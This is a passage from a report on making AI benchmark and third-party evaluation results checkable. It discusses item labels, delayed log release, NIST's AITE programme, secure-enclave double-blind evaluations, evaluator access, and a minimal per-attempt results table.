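Anonymous item scores are enough for a paired interval as long as each item has the same label for every model. A clustered interval also requires a label for the group each item belongs to, such as the passage a question is about. Every Eval Ever can identify an item by a hash, a short code computed from the question and its correct answer. Hashes would have exposed the mismatched product listings, but they are unsafe for a secret multiple-choice test, because anyone who has the question could compute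 the hash for each of the four options and see which one matches. Random labels avoid this problem, provided the evaluator keeps a private list of which question each label refers to.

Zhou and colleagues' data release is close to this approach. They published the outcomes of all 15,840 attempts, the problem identifiers and their analysis code, but not the programs that the models wrote. They attribute the omission to the operational constraints of LeetCode, the site that judged the programs. Outsiders can recompute every interval and ranking from the release and look up the problems on the site.

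Readers can't tell why a program failed, because every failure is recorded as zero. About 1,300 of the attempts exceeded LeetCode's time or memory limits, and its verdicts in such cases aren't always consistent. Another column with the judge's verdict would have let readers check how much these cases affected the results, and would not have required releasing any code.

A delayed release suits benchmarks that developers will eventually retire, since contamination no longer matters much after that. The evaluator can publish a hash of the logs at the start, so that readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. The main drawback of a delay is that errors stay hidden for longer, possibly until buyers have chosen a model. The evaluator can also publish encrypted logs and give the key to people who ask for it. This keeps the text out of automatically collected training data, but anyone with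 the key can leak the contents.

### Private tests run by a third party

NIST launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Data providers contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST has long tested face-recognition systems in a similar way, and it often keeps the test data secret even after an evaluation ends.

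NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and aims to have hundreds of tests, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). The first three tests concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme still has so few tasks.

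The public leaderboard will list each model's scores with "measures of uncertainty". The road map doesn't specify whether these will describe benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, although NIST asks evaluators to make that distinction in its own statistical report. The road map also contains no commitment to publish item-level scores. Publishing those scores under random labels would let outsiders calculate paired intervals without revealing the data.

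A third party can also test a model without either side showing its secrets to the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this mutual privacy, since developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their test questions. One way to achieve it is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The main steps are:

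1. Both sides agree on the software that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads it, and the chip signs a record of exactly what it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains that nobody can extract the signing key from the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature before sending its encrypted model or questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and returns the results to the evaluator.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test one of its proprietary models, a version of Gemini Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, report that the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and Google could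 not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

This solves the problem of providers logging test questions, but it doesn't make the results easier for the public to check. The signature proves only which software ran, so readers still have to trust the evaluators that the questions were sound and the answer key was right. One of the evaluators, the auditing organisation AVERI, took no payment for the work, according to a statement quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

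### When access doesn't produce evidence

Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection, and the article discusses how to make the results of that access useful. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) offers a practical test for any evaluation, which is to ask what it measured and what claims the measurement supports.

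The UK institute designed its tests of the model B4 and had every log, which is more access than most outside evaluators get. B4's refusals still left its real ability unclear, but only someone with the logs could have known that refusals were the problem.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

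Secrecy about the process makes the results even harder to use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises a White House evaluation framework that does not disclose its criteria, the companies it covers or the partners who get early access. Outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators were independent or the tests were suitable, so they have to take the conclusion on trust.

Approved reviewers can make their conclusions easier to check without publishing confidential logs. They can state how many items and attempts they used, what they weren't allowed to see, and whether the developer could edit their report. In most cases they can also publish the score for each item.

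### A minimum record

The most useful low-cost release is a table with one row per attempt. For item 6 of Table A, it might look like this:

| Item | Group | Run | Score | How the attempt ended | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q6 | g2 | 1 | 1 | Correct answer | s1 |
| q6 | g2 | 2 | 1 | Correct answer | s1 |
| q6 | g2 | 3 | 0 | Wrong answer | s1 |
| q6 | g2 | 4 | 0 | Out of time | s1 |

The code "s1" stands for a short note listing the model version, provider, harness, scaffold, prompt, temperature, limits and grader. The evaluator writes the note once and adds a new code only if one of these changes. The item, run, score and settings columns are essential. The group column lets readers compute clustered intervals, and the column on how the attempt ended separates wrong answers from refusals, crashes and timeouts. Even with 2,500 attempts, the table is well under a megabyte.

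A results table also needs a row for each attempt that produced no response. In the LeetCode experiment, five requests to GPT-4.1 for one problem returned nothing, so Zhou and colleagues dropped that problem for all 16 models. Dropping it changed pass rates by up to 0.72 points. They disclosed this, but readers of a table without those rows might not notice that anything was missing.

If the evaluator stores the full logs under the same item and run labels as the published results, a reviewer who notices an odd result can ask for that one log. Checking one log for personal data or dangerous content takes far less work than preparing the whole archive for release.
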